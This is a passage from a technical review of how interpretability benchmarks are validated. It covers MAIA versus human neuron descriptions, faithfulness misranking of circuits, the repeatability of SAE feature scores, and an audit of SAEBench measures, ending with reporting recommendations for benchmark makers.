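Another experiment used only the quarter of neurons that the experts had described. With DALL-E 3 as its image generator, MAIA scored 4.64 in ResNet-152, 1.88 in DINO and 4.34 in CLIP, beating the experts' printed averages in two of the three networks. But DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures, which may have given this version of MAIA an advantage, because its experiments could show which of DALL-E 3's pictures of, for example, a "Venetian mask" activate a neuron.

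The test with real photographs is better evidence. It used the same 25 neurons for every explainer and needed neither an image generator nor a language model to judge the descriptions. The experts did best in all three networks, by 7, 14 and 4 points. The paper's margins of error are 4 to 6 points for each figure, so the 14-point lead in DINO is convincing, but the 4-point lead in CLIP could be chance. Describing real neurons well therefore seems to depend on something that experts do better than MAIA and that the artificial neurons barely test. The photograph test would be worth repeating on the artificial neurons to check this.

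The tests on artificial neurons did show the same larger difference as those on real neurons, since MILAN came last in nearly every test on both. When methods are closer together, even their ranking on real neurons depends on the measure. MAIA had a higher average activation than CLIP-Dissect in all three networks, but CLIP-Dissect did better in *Beyond Top Activations*, where people's ratings had to fit the whole range of activations. That study used other networks and ran MAIA with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V, so the measure may not be the only reason. Before checking a benchmark against a ranking on real neurons, researchers have to decide which ranking matters.

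#### Planted and natural circuits

Circuit researchers score a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and measuring how closely the output still matches the original. They call this match *faithfulness*. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They used ten planted circuits from InterpBench and four natural ones that researchers had found in pretrained language models.

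They started from each known circuit and made many variants of the same size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others. They counted one variant as better than another if it gave the same answer as the full model on more of 100 new prompts. On one of the four natural tasks, which compares years, they counted correct answers instead. A *misranking* is a pair in which the worse circuit gets the higher faithfulness score.

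The replacement signals can come from another prompt, be averaged over many prompts, or be zeros. The table gives the share of variant pairs that are misranked, averaged over the paper's results for each task.

| Replacement signals | Planted circuits | Natural circuits |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Averages | 6.5% | 16.0% |
| Zeros | 33.7% | 31.3% |

The planted circuits pass the ranking check. Using signals from another prompt caused the fewest errors and using zeros caused the most on all ten planted tasks, and the same order held on three of the four natural ones. But the planted circuits' error rates are less representative. They suggest that averages misrank about one pair in 15, while the natural circuits suggest one in six.

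Signals from another prompt also had a built-in advantage, because Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to decide which circuit was better. With these signals, most errors on the natural circuits were small. The wrongly preferred circuit did only 1 to 4 points worse on average, and some of those differences could be noise.

A benchmark can use realistic networks and still be too easy if its wrong answers are unrealistic. The edited circuits were easier to rank than circuits found by search. Faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found in the same pretrained models, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Search methods use scores like faithfulness to choose connections, so they may well find circuits with unusually high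 scores.

In the small HyVE comparison, planted circuits were a worse guide to how well explainers do on a real model. Gemini ranked first among the explainers on InterpBench's planted circuits but last on the circuit from Llama.

### Testing the score on a practical task

A benchmark score is more useful if it predicts how well a method does at a practical task, such as making a classifier more robust. To check this, researchers choose a task with its own measure of success, run several methods on it, and see whether those with higher benchmark scores do better. The benchmark fails this check if they don't, or if a simple method that uses no descriptions does just as well.

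Rott Shaham and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds comes close to this. Each breed's usual background changed between training and testing. The table compares MAIA's choice of neurons with several alternatives.

| Neurons used | Accuracy on new backgrounds |
|---|---|
| 50 that a statistical method found most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of those 50, at random | 70.5% |
| 22 that the statistical method preferred | 75.7% |
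| 23 with dog-related descriptions from MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen in the same way from GPT-4V's descriptions | 69.0% |
| 22 that MAIA chose | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen statistically with some balanced pictures | 86.5% |

MAIA beat MILAN here, as it did on the artificial neurons, and the controls show that it didn't succeed simply by using fewer neurons. MILAN's descriptions helped very little. Replacing MILAN with GPT-4V, a much more capable model, made the result worse than an average random choice. Apparently, a better captioning model isn't enough if it sees only the pictures that activate a neuron most and can't run experiments.

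The agreement between the two rankings is weak evidence that the artificial neurons represent real ones, because it involves only two main explainers and one network. MAIA also had an advantage unrelated to its descriptions. Its instructions were to decide whether each neuron responded to a single breed in every setting, while people had to choose MILAN's neurons from general descriptions. The dataset's pictures also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to the generator MAIA used, so MAIA's test pictures probably looked more like the training data than they would in most applications.

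Success on a practical task doesn't prove that a description is correct, because someone might keep the same useful neuron whether it is described as "dogs" or "dogs on grass". A few balanced pictures also worked better than any description (last row of the table), so the task is a fair test of explainers only when researchers don't have such pictures.

### Whether scores repeat

All these comparisons assume that a method would get much the same score if someone ran the test again. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* for descriptions of SAE features. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and about 250 features in most experiments. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

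- the collection of texts (general web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of example texts
- the model that writes the descriptions
- the wording of a description, with its meaning unchanged

They scored the descriptions by simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*, which measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly all contain the described concept. Their main measure of repeatability is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

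ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the real differences between features have a variance of 0.01 and rerunning adds a variance of 0.03, the ICC is 0.25, and most of the difference between two features' scores is noise. The researchers call an ICC below 0.5 poor. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
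|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing a new random set of texts changed the ranking of the features almost completely. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in two different draws had about as many features in common as two random lists of ten from the 250 features, which share 0.4 on average. The features that rank as "most interpretable" in a single run therefore rank there mostly by luck.

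The four settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every scoring method and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

These scores may still be useful for comparing SAEs. The comparison sets the combined variation from four sources against the variation from one, and the SAEs may have been about equally easy to describe. Noise in individual features' scores also largely averages out. If a new draw typically changes a feature's score by 0.2, it changes the average over 250 features by only about 0.013. The choice of texts is a bigger problem for averages, since the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across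 the four collections. Two papers that used different texts could easily report a difference of 0.1 between equally good SAEs.

Some of the effect of changing the texts is expected, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, which this doesn't explain well. The study used one judge and looked at one layer of each model, so it doesn't cover every source of instability.

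Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws before interpreting a difference. They treat the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is below 0.5, or if the lists of best features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. A score that passes can still be invalid because, as Chen points out, a shortcut present in every setting adds no variation, so this kind of test can't detect it.

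### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, combined tests of repeatability with a comparison against known correct answers. Chanin, who also co-developed SynthSAEBench, examined six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models:

- *Sparse probing* finds the few SAE features that best indicate a property, such as whether a text is in French, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the property from them.
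- *sae-probes* does the same with 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the classifier more carefully.
- *Automated interpretation* scores descriptions of features by detection.
- *RAVEL* uses SAE features to change one fact, such as a city's country, and checks whether the model's other knowledge about the city stays the same.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier that confuses, for example, profession with gender. It then turns off the features most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
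- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) turns off the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than those for other professions.

Chanin argues that a good measure should give the same SAE the same score each time, give better scores as an SAE trains, and show differences between SAEs that are larger than its noise. It should also rank SAEs consistently when minor settings change, and agree with their true quality where that can be calculated.

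#### Repeatability and training

To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B with different random seeds. The smallest reliable difference between two SAEs, each tested once, is about 3.9 times the standard deviation of those runs. For automated interpretation, that difference was 0.016 on an average score of 0.839, which fits with averages over many features being fairly stable. For TPP at its usual setting, which turns off ten features, it was about 0.039 on an average score of 0.025, so an SAE would need to score more than twice the average for a single run to show that it was better.

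Chanin then trained four clearly different SAEs and tested them repeatedly during training. TPP scores fell as training continued if the test turned off 50 or more features, and SCR scores fell for two of the four SAEs even at SCR's usual setting of ten features. Taken literally, these scores mean training makes an SAE worse, but the other main measures improved.

Telling similar SAEs apart was much harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random starts for each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be distinguished from noise. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's main score. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three random starts. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very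 different SAEs, but only 0.08 for the similar ones. Papers that propose a new SAE usually compare it with similar ones.

#### Comparing scores with known quality

A test can give perfectly repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's data, where the true features are known, and recreated three of the tests. For example, a sparse probing question became "is feature 1,347 present?" Chanin then checked whether SAEs with higher scores had also recovered the true feature directions better.

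Sparse probing did well. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well an SAE had recovered the features, depending on the type of question and the number of features used. TPP scores at the usual setting were almost unrelated to recovery, with a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 when it turned off ten features, but −0.64 when it turned off 500. Even at ten, it ranked an artificial SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

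The table combines these results with those from another of Chanin's experiments, which shuffled the directions of an SAE for Gemma so that each feature was active at the right times but had the wrong direction.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality | Score falls when directions are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (5 features) | 0.008 | Not tested separately | No |
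| Sparse probing (5 features) | 0.012 | 0.48 to 0.87 across settings | No |
| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | Not testable | No |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.004 | Not testable | Yes |
| SCR (10 features) | 0.031 | 0.65 | Yes |
| TPP (10 features) | 0.039 | −0.03 | Yes |

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable measure and accepts sparse probing, automated interpretation, RAVEL's main score and the reconstruction measures. Chanin advises against using SCR, TPP and RAVEL's two other scores.

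These recommendations have limits. Automated interpretation and RAVEL passed without being compared with true quality, because synthetic features have no meanings to describe and no language model to edit. Three of the recommended measures also can't detect an SAE whose directions are completely wrong, because they depend only on when each feature is active. This may not matter for detecting a concept, but it matters a lot for changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a feature's direction. Sparse probing also reaches a ceiling. At one setting, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest questions, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

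#### Whether the synthetic data can support this

Validating a measure on synthetic data assumes that the data resemble a language model's activations in the ways that matter to that measure. Chanin now uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench, which is partly circular, because one reason to consider SynthSAEBench realistic is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on it, as they do on SAEBench. But some of the patterns that SynthSAEBench reproduces don't depend on SAEBench's scores.

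Chanin responds mainly by repeating the test on three altered versions of the data: one with rarer features, one with more common features, and one with features that vary more in strength. For trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across these versions. Sparse probing did better overall but had a correlation of zero in one version, which Chanin attributes to an irregular relationship between quality and the number of active features. Each version had only five trained SAEs, so chance could easily produce large swings.

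All the versions also represent every feature as a fixed direction, so none of them tests the most important assumption, that real networks represent features this way. Chanin accepts that a measure's success here doesn't prove it is correct for language models, and says the results still need to be extended to other kinds of synthetic data.

The case against TPP and SCR is still strong, because they also failed on a real language model, where TPP was too noisy and both could get worse with training. Support for sparse probing depends more on the synthetic data. Its repeatability on real models is well established, but the evidence connecting it with true features comes from data that researchers designed.

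### What benchmark makers should report

Each item below would have exposed a failure that researchers have already found:

- **The reference model's error rate for each system, with the date of the audit.** GenEval underrated some newer image generators far more than older ones.
- **The ranking under an unrelated reference.** A change of reference algorithm moved Active Search from last to first in camera re-localisation.
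- **How well each label predicts its own artificial neuron.** FIND's "linguistics" neuron also responded to unrelated words.
- **The best score possible without reading the explanation, and the judge's score with shuffled explanations.** Chen's rule for counting marks outscored the language models.
- **The texts, the number of random draws, the explainer's version and a measure of repeatability.** In van der Ben and colleagues' study, a new draw replaced nearly all of the ten best features.
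- **The smallest difference that exceeds the noise.** For TPP, this was larger than the average score.
- **Scores for a perfect system and a deliberately damaged one.** SCR placed perfect features below those of 11 trained SAEs, and sparse probing missed shuffled directions.
- **The ranking of several methods on artificial and real components, by the same measure.** MAIA matched human experts on artificial neurons but not when people used the descriptions to recognise what activates real ones.
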